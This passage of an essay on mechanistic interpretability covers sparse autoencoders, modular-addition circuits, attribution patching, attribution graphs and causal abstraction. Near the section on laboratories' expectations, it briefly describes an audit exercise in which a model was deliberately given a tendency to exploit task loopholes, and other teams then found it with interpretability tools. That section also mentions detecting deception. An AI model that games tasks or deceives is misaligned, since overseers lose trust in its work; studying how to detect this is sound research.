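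An experiment with chess players came close to doing this. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023), including Kim, looked for concepts represented as directions in the activations of AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. They kept only the concepts that another program could learn from examples, which ruled out 96% of the candidates. Four grandmasters then chose moves in some positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in the same positions, and chose moves in new ones. According to Kim, all four improved, some significantly, though none learned every concept.

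The grandmasters received only positions chosen to illustrate a concept, without explanations. Their success shows that experts can learn from a program's internal concepts without having names for them. But Kim doesn't describe a comparison group that studied randomly chosen AlphaZero moves, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the concepts.

### Language models that explain themselves

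Recent simulation tests mostly concern language models, which can explain their own answers in words. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Participants saw a question and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to an altered question, first without its explanation and then with it. The explanations improved the predictions of both people and other language models acting as judges. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, all released by the end of 2024.

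The average gain was about 0.31 for the weaker judge and 0.15 for the stronger one, on a scale where 1 means every prediction is correct. The gains were similar whether the model wrote out its reasoning before answering or justified its answer afterwards. On one kind of altered question, the weaker judge scored 0.405 without explanations. Random guessing would score 0.5, so the judge probably declined to predict some answers, and part of its gain may come from declining less often with explanations.

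*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a counterfactual simulation test to compare explanations of this kind, which are not sensitivities, with attributions put into words. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports Hong and Roth's finding that written-out reasoning was substantially more useful for prediction than attributions. This is unsurprising for questions about facts. If a model is asked whether Aristotle used a laptop, an attribution might show that "Aristotle" and "laptop" mattered to the answer. A sentence saying that Aristotle lived more than 2,000 years before laptops also lets a reader predict the answer for Plato.

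But that sentence may not describe how the model reached its answer. Hong and Roth cite evidence that such explanations can be unrelated to that process. An explanation may help just by stating a fact that the model has also learned. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* finds that language models used as simulators can make predictions without using the explanations. For example, a judge that has learned when Aristotle lived can answer the question itself and predict that the other model will give the same answer. This may be why the stronger judge gained less from explanations.

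Attributions also did badly in an earlier test of language models. In 2023, Edmund Mills and colleagues published ALMANACS, a benchmark in which one language model predicts another's answers. On average across topics, none of the explanations they tried, including integrated gradients, led to better predictions than no explanation.

### Feeling that one understands

People's opinions of whether an explanation helped them are a poor guide to whether it did, though asking for them is much easier than testing predictions. Hase and Bansal's students rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, on a scale from 1 to 7. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for the reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for the personal records. These ranges include both no relationship and a modest one. Students also rated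 the combination of all four methods among the best, although it did not clearly improve their predictions.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a similar gap in their first experiment. People were more confident in the model with two visible coefficients than in the eight-input model with hidden coefficients, but they followed its predictions no more closely. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment. Rossberg and colleagues' questionnaire also measures how well people think they understand an input. It may help a designer avoid obviously confusing inputs, but only a prediction test can show whether people reason correctly with the rest.

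### Can people predict without understanding?

Colin and colleagues hold that people understand a model's rules if they can use those rules to predict its outputs correctly. This fits the definition of intelligibility used here and resembles de Regt's criterion for scientific theories. But a person can also predict correctly by recognising the animal in the picture or remembering similar examples, without any idea of how the classifier works.

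How much a good score shows depends on the test cases. Someone who mistakes four-bit parity for OR will correctly predict the explained case, 0000, and its four single flips, but she will be right about only nine of all 16 cases. A test limited to those five cases can't reveal her mistake. A low score can also mislead, because someone may know a model's method but be unable to do the calculation in her head.

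Someone could get a perfect score without knowing which algorithm a network uses, and holistic understanding in Kästner and Crook's sense would require that knowledge. An experimenter could test for it by asking what the network would output if a particular unit were removed.

### A fair comparison

To compare sensitivities with accounts of a model's parts, researchers would need to test both on the same model. They could show everyone the same example outputs and randomly assign each person to also study local sensitivities, a description of the parts, an irrelevant explanation, or nothing more. Each group should have the same amount of time, because a description of the parts is usually longer and people can learn a lot from extra examples. During the test, nobody should see the explanations, and half of the model's outputs should be wrong.

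The test cases should include small changes to a single input, changes to several inputs at once, and entirely different cases. If people learn only local facts from sensitivities, the group that studied sensitivities should do well on the small changes but lose its advantage as the cases become less like the original. If understanding a model requires knowing its parts, the group that studied the parts should do better on the most different cases, even if no question asks about the network's internal units. Some of the models should follow a simple rule, such as relying on snow, and others should not, because a test using only the husky example would favour attribution maps.

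Such a study would have to be large. Hase and Bansal had about 200 predictions for each method on each kind of data, and their results were uncertain by roughly nine percentage points either way. Reducing that to three points would take about nine times as many predictions, or 1,800 for each combination of method and data. The study would also need an accurate description of the model's parts, which is much easier to produce for a small network or a single circuit than for a large language model.

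## Can building blocks be found in large networks?

Researchers can explain a model's parts only if it has parts that people can describe. They have found the clearest examples in very small networks that do arithmetic. Such parts are much harder to find in large language models, partly because a neuron in them often has no single meaning.

### Addition as rotation

Modular addition is ordinary addition, except that the total starts again from 0 when it reaches a fixed number P. On a clock, where P is 12, ten o'clock plus three hours is one o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add modulo 113. The network had roughly 226,000 weights and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised these pairs and failed on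 the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it became almost perfect on the unseen pairs too. Researchers call this kind of delayed improvement *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm behind this improvement. The network places each number on a circle, and a *frequency* k determines how far apart neighbouring numbers are, namely k/113 of a full turn. With w = 2πk/113, the steps are as follows:

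1. Represent a and b by the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb.
2. Combine these into the sine and cosine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which has its highest value, 1, when c is correct.
4. Add up the results for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and choose the c with the highest total.

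For example, 100 + 50 is 150, or 37 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 100 is at 140.2° and 50 is at 70.1°. These angles add up to 210.3°, the angle of 37, so 37 gets a cosine of 1. But eight steps at this frequency make almost a full turn, so 45 is only 3.2° away from 37 and gets 0.998. The other frequencies separate the two answers. At frequency 35, 45 is 172° away from 37 and gets −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4.

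To test this account, Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the main hidden layer with formulas that each used a single frequency. The network's accuracy did not change, and its loss (the error that training minimises) rose by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output increased the loss significantly, but keeping only those five reduced it by 70%.

This is very good evidence that training can produce parts that people can describe. However, the mapping was already intelligible. Anyone can predict this network's outputs by adding two numbers and taking a remainder, without knowing anything about circles. Researchers studying a large language model don't have such a simple formula to guide them. Nanda and colleagues also warn that their analysis took a lot of manual effort, and that larger models use more circuits for much harder tasks.

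### Clocks and pizzas

Similar networks may add in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the method above the *Clock* algorithm. They trained networks of two designs to add modulo 59. One had ordinary *attention*, a step that sets how much each input position contributes to the next calculation. The other gave every position the same fixed weight. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the second design used a different method, which they call the *Pizza* algorithm.

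A Pizza network averages the two numbers' points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies on the same line through the centre as the midpoints between 12 and 1 and between 6 and 7. All three pairs add up to 1 on the clock, so the line identifies the sum. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint between 4 and 10 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 5 and 11, although the sums are 2 and 4.

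With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies. It was right 32.8% of the time with only one circle left in place and 91.4% with three.

The two algorithms also give different scores to possible answers. The Clock's score for c is cos(w(a + b − c)). The Pizza's score is the same cosine multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so it also depends on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention and found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

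Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that there are two algorithms. For *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they downloaded one trained network of each design from Zhong and colleagues. In both, the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency formed the disc expected from a Pizza, with more than 99% of their variation in two dimensions. They conclude that both designs implement the same algorithm and that the Clock doesn't occur naturally.

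McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe the shared algorithm in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* as an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of numbers, and the correct answer is the one that all the frequencies support. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of P.

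In all of these accounts, the networks place numbers on circles and use a few frequencies. The accounts differ on how the networks combine the two angles. It is a little worrying that experts can disagree about such a small network when they know exactly what function it computes, although the points of agreement may be enough for many purposes.

Researchers can also miss simple parts by describing a network in the wrong terms, so a failed search for parts is only weak evidence that a network has none. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to need nearly every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that this was an artefact of using frequencies suited to addition. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of a single base, and multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example,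 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the network needs only a few frequencies and the algorithm reduces to addition.

### More features than neurons

Neurons are the obvious parts to examine in a large network, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Such a neuron doesn't work as a variable in Olah's comparison with software, because its activation could indicate any of the four.

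A common explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more learned features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. There can't be more directions at right angles to one another than there are neurons. But *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains that a space with many dimensions has room for far more directions that are *almost* at right angles, so the features interfere with one another only slightly.

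Suppose a network has two neurons and represents three features, whose directions are 120° apart. A later layer measures how strongly each feature is active by projecting the activations onto that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, the three measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to 0, as ReLU units do, gives the correct strengths. If the second feature is also active with a strength of 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature appears half as strong as it is. If all three are active with a strength of 1, they cancel out and all three measurements are 0.

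So superposition works well only if features are *sparse*, meaning that few are active at once. Rare features are likely candidates for it, while common ones may need directions that overlap less with others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which developed the idea in small artificial networks, points out that this matches what researchers see in InceptionV1, where later layers have more polysemantic neurons and also represent rarer things, such as floppy ears rather than edges. The curve circuit was therefore probably easier to understand than most of the network.

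The same paper is much less certain that its results about the geometry of features apply to real models. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. It also questions whether each feature corresponds to a single direction. If some don't, a method that looks only for directions will miss some of what the network represents.

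### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that researchers train to separate features in superposition. It takes the activations x from one layer of a model and approximates them as a combination of a few learned directions:

x ≈ x̂ = Wz + b

Each column of W is a direction, z lists how active each direction is, and b is a constant. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, z comes from multiplying x by another matrix, adding a constant and applying a function such as ReLU. Training standardly minimises the average of

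‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the activation strengths, which favours using few features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Another common version, TopK, leaves out the second term and keeps only the k strongest features.

This method has found some convincing parts. Anthropic used it to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the tests. The feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and it was strongest only when the bridge was present. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge. This shows that the feature affects the output and is not just correlated with the bridge.

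In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, says the company found more than 30 million features in this model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, of which 30 million would be at most 3%. Researchers can't easily check such estimates because nobody has a list of a real model's features to compare them with.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) got around this by creating artificial activations from features they had chosen. They used 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and made some features much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common,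 TopK recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible, but one of the other types recovered only three of the 3,200 features.

Real activations may be easier or harder than random directions. In a test on real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with ones trained while some components stayed at or near their random starting values.

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
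|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In the partly random versions, the other components still learned from the data. In one version, each direction could also move up to about 37° from its random starting point. But a direction that started at right angles to a true feature would still be at least 53° away from it, and few people would call that a match. High scores on these tests are therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

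Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that explained variance can overstate how well an autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations. A few activations in language models are so large that nearly all the variance may lie in a single direction, so an autoencoder can score well by reconstructing little besides that direction. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but failed to explain a third of the variance in the other directions, which together contained only about 0.11% of the total.

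The large activations also affected which features seemed important. Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points and ranked features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 highest-ranked features had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

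This fault can be corrected. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and restored it afterwards, 73–99.5% of the top features in the affected models had a match. A small penalty on activation strength had a similar effect. But across whole dictionaries of features, the share with a match stayed between 44% and 68%. Their standard autoencoders also left 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Larger autoencoders might leave less unexplained, since these were fairly small, with four features per dimension.

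*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends testing reconstruction, recovery of known features and preservation of the model's behaviour separately. The interpretation of the Golden Gate Bridge feature is better supported than most because researchers checked both what activates it and what happens when they change it. Doing this by hand for 30 million features would be impractical.

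### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even if researchers find features they trust, they may disagree about how the features work together. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) examined networks that were trained on simple yes-or-no functions and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Many different circuits within the same network reproduced its outputs, and a single circuit often had several possible interpretations.

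Redundancy can lead a researcher to describe a network incompletely. Suppose a network contains two copies of a circuit for OR, and outputs 1 if either copy does. Each copy alone reproduces every output of the network, so a researcher who stops after finding the first will describe the function correctly but miss the second copy.

Either copy is enough to predict outputs, but an engineer who wants to remove the behaviour has to disable both. Further tests can rule out some explanations. For example, if deleting one copy leaves the output unchanged, that copy can't be the whole mechanism.

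However, more than one explanation may pass such tests. Méloux and colleagues compared internal states as well as outputs and still found several algorithms that matched the same network. They consider it reasonable not to require a unique explanation if it only has to support prediction and control. Madsen and colleagues cite this work to argue that researchers should build interpretable parts into a model during training, so that people don't have to choose between explanations afterwards.

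Some evidence also suggests that different explanations have more in common than they appear to. Delisle and Tan report earlier work which found that individual features often don't recur between autoencoders, but the subspaces they span largely do. Two autoencoders may therefore capture much of the same information but divide it up differently. That would give us more confidence in the information they capture, but make it harder to claim that either set of features is *the* set of variables the model uses.

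### The difficulty of searching

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Federico Adolfi and colleagues (2025) prove that many versions of the problem of finding circuits are intractable for simple neural networks, including finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour. Many of these problems remain intractable even if an approximate answer is good enough.

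A blind search is hopeless. The hidden layer of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied has 512 neurons, so there are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, sets of neurons to try. Nanda and colleagues instead noticed regular patterns in the network, used them to form a hypothesis, and tested it.

Hardness results of this kind concern the worst case, which training may seldom produce. Simon's burglar can open the safe quickly if its dials click, and whether large networks have anything like those clicks is an empirical question. People also don't need the *smallest* circuit, since one that is 20% larger may be just as easy to understand. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that some more modest problems are tractable and still useful.

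The results are more troubling for anyone who wants a guarantee, because a method that relies on finding patterns can identify a good circuit without establishing that it has found everything relevant. When someone is checking a model for dangerous behaviour, the parts the search missed may be the important ones.

### Spaghetti code

Large models may be too tangled to understand. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, considered what would happen if somebody trained a human-level system only for capability and then tried to read it as a program. He guessed that the likely result would be "spaghetti code", with so many modules and interactions that no team of people could understand it.

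Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) raise a similar worry about present methods in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They compare such models to other complex systems, which scientists often study at a higher level without tracking every component. They recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns of activity spread across the network.

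Olah's comparison with an operating system is a good reply to the complaint about length, but it works only if a person can study one part without constantly needing the others. Thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs. A person can follow the connections if each feature interacts with only a few others, but naming every feature will hardly help if most pairs interact.

Another reply is that people only have to understand the systems they decide to build, and they can train those to be less tangled. Madsen and colleagues claim some success with this. As they increased training computation, their models predicted named concepts more accurately and relied more on concepts relative to the unexplained remainder. However, these are the developers' own measures, and they mostly concern the concept layer near the output, so the rest of the network could become more tangled without affecting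 them.

Neither side has decisive evidence yet. The variance that autoencoders leave unexplained might have no useful parts, or it might consist of rare features that a better method would find. The modular multiplication case is a reason for some patience, because what looked like a mess turned out to have a short description. But that description relied on mathematics that people had already developed, and there may be no equivalent for most of what a language model has learned.

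### What laboratories now expect

Some researchers have become less ambitious. In 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results from sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and made them a lower priority. Later that year, it said it was moving from complete reverse-engineering towards what it called *pragmatic* interpretability, which judges methods by whether they help with particular problems.

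Anthropic's stated goal is also more limited than understanding the whole mapping. Amodei says the company wants interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and compares this to a doctor using a brain scan to diagnose a disease. In one exercise, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, and some used interpretability tools productively. A doctor can diagnose a tumour without knowing how the brain produces speech, and a tool might likewise detect deception without making the rest of a model intelligible.

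Amodei nevertheless says he would bet strongly on such a scan working on even very advanced models within five to ten years. Anthropic has also begun to trace how features combine into circuits. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude activates a feature for Dallas, then one for Texas, and arrives at Austin. (The methods for tracing such steps raise their own questions about sensitivity.) But Amodei says researchers have found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expects a model to contain millions.

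Research in 2026 has included tests of sparse autoencoders by Korznikov and colleagues and by Delisle and Tan. In July, Wes Gurnee and colleagues published work on *verbalizable* representations, meaning internal representations that can be put into words. If models could reliably name what they represent, researchers would have much less labelling to do, but they would still need to find out how the representations interact.

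Beckmann and Queloz describe mechanistic interpretability as "pre-paradigmatic", a term from Thomas Kuhn's philosophy of science. The field has many interesting results but little agreement on an overall framework. The description still seems accurate, since researchers disagree about what a feature is and which tests would show they had found one.

### A hierarchy or a list

A collection of parts is not yet a hierarchical decomposition, because the parts must also combine into larger ones.

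The network for modular addition meets this requirement. At the top level, it adds the scores from five frequencies. At the next level down, the neurons divide into groups that each work with one frequency, such as the 44 neurons for frequency 14. The connections from each group to the output contain almost nothing except that group's frequency, so the network is close to being nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. The curve circuit in InceptionV1 is also hierarchical, and Amodei describes a car detector that looks for wheels below the car's body.

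By contrast, a standard sparse autoencoder produces a flat list of features. Its objective doesn't reward grouping them into larger units, so the absence of a hierarchy in its output doesn't show that the model lacks one. *Tree SAE* (2026) tries to learn hierarchies of features directly, and compares its method with *Matryoshka* autoencoders, which also arrange features in levels. In a Matryoshka autoencoder with 49,000 features and four levels, an average of about 64 features were active at a time, and 51 of them belonged to a single level, so most of the description was still a list.

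Placing a feature for poodles under a feature for dogs in such a hierarchy shows how the concepts are related, but not how the network uses them. The network might compute "dog" from "poodle", compute "poodle" from "dog", or compute both separately from earlier features. To understand the computation, people need to know which features produce which others, as they already do for the curve detectors.

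Beckmann and Queloz propose a different kind of hierarchy for language models, with three levels. At the lowest level, features represent concepts. At the next, connections between features represent facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. At the highest, a compact circuit captures a general rule that replaces many separate facts, as happened when the addition network stopped relying on memorised sums. These levels classify what a model has learned by how general it is, but they don't show that the circuits consist of the facts, or that the whole model divides into a manageable number of circuits. Beckmann and Queloz also think models still use memorised text and crude shortcuts alongside the more general mechanisms. An account of one circuit may therefore leave out several other processes that affect the same output.

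Researchers have found hierarchies in small networks and in pieces of larger ones. For a whole language model, they have a very long and incomplete list of features and have identified a few of the connections between them. They can use this list to learn a good deal about particular outputs. To reason about the model's behaviour in general, they would also need to know which features they can safely treat as a group, and nobody has yet worked that out for a large model.

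## Do the methods that find building blocks rest on local sensitivity?

Researchers usually look for a network's building blocks by changing a value inside it and recording how the output changes. This is local sensitivity analysis applied to an internal value instead of an input. Anyone who rejects input sensitivities because each one concerns a single case therefore needs a reason to trust the evidence for circuits more.

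### Activation patching

The basic test is *activation patching*. Suppose a language model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A researcher runs the model on the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and stores the activations of one component, such as a neuron or a layer. She then runs the Dallas prompt again, but overwrites that component's activations with the stored ones. If the score for "Austin" falls sharply, the answer depended on something that the component carries. If M(a) is the score when the component's activation is a, and a′ is the stored value, the effect is

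Δ = M(a′) − M(a).

Patching can tell apart networks that input sensitivities cannot, such as the two that compute x² − y², one by subtracting squares and the other by multiplying x + y by x − y. At x = 3, y = 2, the subtracting network holds the values 9 and 4, and the multiplying network holds 5 and 1. At x = 4, y = 2, their first values are 16 and 6. If a researcher copies each of these into the same network's x = 3 run, the subtracting network outputs 16 − 4 = 12 and the multiplying network outputs 6 × 1 = 6.

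The result is still local. Raising x + y by 1 inside the multiplying network adds 1 to the output at x = 3, y = 2, but adds 3 at x = 5, y = 2, because the other factor is 1 at the first point and 3 at the second.

### The gradient approximation

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which is too slow for a large model. *Attribution patching* estimates the effects from a gradient:

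Δ̂ = ∇ₐM · (a′ − a)

One backward pass gives this gradient for all the components. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) says that researchers typically screen components this way, then run real patches only on a short list.

The estimate has the same weaknesses as input gradients. Sarpong and Commey use the function 1 − e^(−5a), which rises steeply at first and then levels off, to show how a gradient can miss an input's effect. In the table, a is an internal value that is patched in both directions.

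| Patch | True effect | Gradient estimate | One curvature correction | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a from 1 to 0 | −0.99 | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.87 |
| a from 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 5.00 | −7.50 | 0.79 |

Zhang and Wang's correction adds ½δᵀHδ to the estimate, where δ is a′ − a and H contains the second derivatives of M. When the patch is large, a single correction can overshoot, so they also divide the path into smaller steps and correct each one.

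Zhang and Wang tested attribution patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, its average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. One correction reduced the error in 13 combinations but raised it from 22% to 47% in the other. On the five fact-recall tasks, the error was still 32–64% after five corrected steps.

They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not from the patched component. *AtP* (2024) describes one such response. Attention turns scores into weights that add up to 1. If one weight is already close to 1, a small change in the scores has almost no effect, but a large change may have a big one. Recomputing the attention weights exactly, and using the gradient only for what comes after them, avoids this error.

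The accuracy of the approximation is hard to predict. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and true effects in two models that control robots. In one, the correlation was 0.946. In the other, attribution patching predicted that changes to directions would have the largest positive effect of any kind of change, but the true effect was negative. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a weak relationship between estimated and true effects (R² = 0.27), with estimates typically about twice the true effects.

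A researcher can check any component on her short list with a real patch, so the greater danger is leaving an important component off the list. In Zhang and Wang's example, attribution patching underestimated the effect of a GPT-2 attention head by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, although it ranked seventh by its true effect.

### Attribution graphs

Patching shows that a component matters, but not how it works with the others. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore connect many small effects into an *attribution graph*, which runs from the words of one prompt to one output. Their procedure at Anthropic has five steps:

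1. Train a *replacement model*. Its learned features do the work of the original model's MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. As with sparse autoencoders, only a few features are active at a time. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. Adjust the replacement to one prompt. Add back whatever error it makes at each layer, and freeze the attention weights and the scaling of activations at their values for that prompt. The adjusted model then gives exactly the original output.
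3. Calculate the effect of each active feature s on each later feature t as a_s × w, where a_s is the activation of s and w is the derivative of t's total input with respect to a_s, with the frozen parts held fixed.
4. Prune the graph, since even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The default setting removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and about a fifth of the explained behaviour.
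5. Test the resulting hypothesis by changing features in the original model.

Each connection is therefore a local sensitivity multiplied by an activation. These products add up to t's total input because freezing the other parts makes the effects between features linear. For a nonlinear function, the inputs multiplied by their local sensitivities may not add up to the output.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such a graph to trace Claude's steps from Dallas through Texas to Austin. They grouped related features by hand and found a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the two-step path.

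They then tested the path in Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made Claude complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features they had found with the Oakland prompt, Claude answered "Sacramento".

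A graph for 36 + 59 had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column but kept the tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Claude answered 91. The graph correctly separated the two kinds of path but did not predict the exact answer.

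### Coverage and errors

The researchers selected these examples from their successes. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but say that even then they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Neuronpedia reports that researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the work.

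Without the adjustments for each prompt, the replacement model is much less accurate. The largest one for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. (The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.)

Freezing attention also hides some of the most interesting steps. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A to C. The graph showed that Claude said "B" because a feature marked B as the correct answer, but not how Claude knew that 1945 was correct. A graph also leaves out inactive features by default. Claude has features for being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. Explaining why Claude answered a question may therefore require a feature that was not active.

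To check the connections more generally, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed one feature at a time and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graphs' predictions. The replacement model and the original responded fairly similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Some of the agreement is automatic because the method holds earlier layers at the values the graph implies, so Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence.

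Ameisen and colleagues compare the adjusted model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. The frozen attention weights and error terms are specific to one prompt, so Lindsey and colleagues had to compute a new graph for the prompt about Oakland. An attribution graph is therefore as local as an input gradient, though much more detailed.

### What the internal steps add

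The California swap still supports the claim that Claude represents the state as a separate step, something input sensitivities at the Dallas prompt could not support. Those sensitivities might show that "Dallas" and "capital" both mattered, but both would also matter if Claude had memorised that Austin goes with Dallas. The claim predicts what will happen when someone replaces the state step, and swapping in features from a different prompt had the predicted effect. We can also use the claim to answer more what-if questions, which makes it deeper in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense.

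Part of this advantage comes from testing a hypothesis, which analysts can also do with inputs, for instance by adding snow to a photograph of a husky. The internal variables matter because they let analysts test *how* the model gets from input to output.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi propose criteria for mechanistic explanations. Such an explanation must concern the network itself, not the software around it. It must also refer to things that exist in the network, follow the causes step by step without gaps, and be open to refutation. An input gradient fails because it gives no steps between input and output. An attribution graph gives steps, but its error terms and frozen attention leave gaps. Its features also belong to the replacement model, so only tests on the original network can show that it has anything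 like them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate values also closely match the network's, layer by layer. "Square both numbers and subtract" is behaviourally faithful to the network that multiplies x + y by x − y, but not explanatorily faithful to it. They define explanatory faithfulness over a particular distribution of inputs, so an explanatorily faithful account can still be wrong about unusual inputs. They also concede that mechanistic interpretability depends on the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, their name for the unproven conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn.

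### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2025) sets out a more exact standard. A researcher writes her account of the network as a small program with named variables, and states which activations in the network correspond to each variable. She then picks two inputs and runs the program on both. She copies a variable's value from one run into the other, and does the same with the corresponding activations in the network. If the program and the network give the same output for every such swap, the program is a *causal abstraction* of the network. In practice, researchers report the share of tested swaps for which the outputs match.

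The account of x² − y² as a difference of squares predicts that the swap described earlier will give 12. The multiplying network gives 6, so the account is wrong for that network, even though it predicts the network's ordinary outputs perfectly.

The method applies activation patching to many pairs of inputs instead of just one. For a function of four bits, there are 16 × 16 = 256 ordered pairs of inputs for each variable, and a computer can check them all. For 20 bits there are about 1.1 trillion, so researchers usually have to test a sample.

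The standard has known loopholes. A program that goes straight from input to output, with no intermediate variables, passes for every network with the right outputs, so passing does not make an account informative. A more serious problem is that the correspondence between activations and variables can perform the computation that the account attributes to the network. The multiplying network holds p = x + y and q = x − y. If x and y are positive, a researcher could declare that ((p + q)/2)² is the variable x² and ((p − q)/2)² is the variable y². At x = 3, y = 2, these equal 9 and 4. To replace 9 with 16, she has to set p to 6 and q to 2. The network then outputs 12, as the account predicts, so the multiplying network passes as one that subtracts squares.

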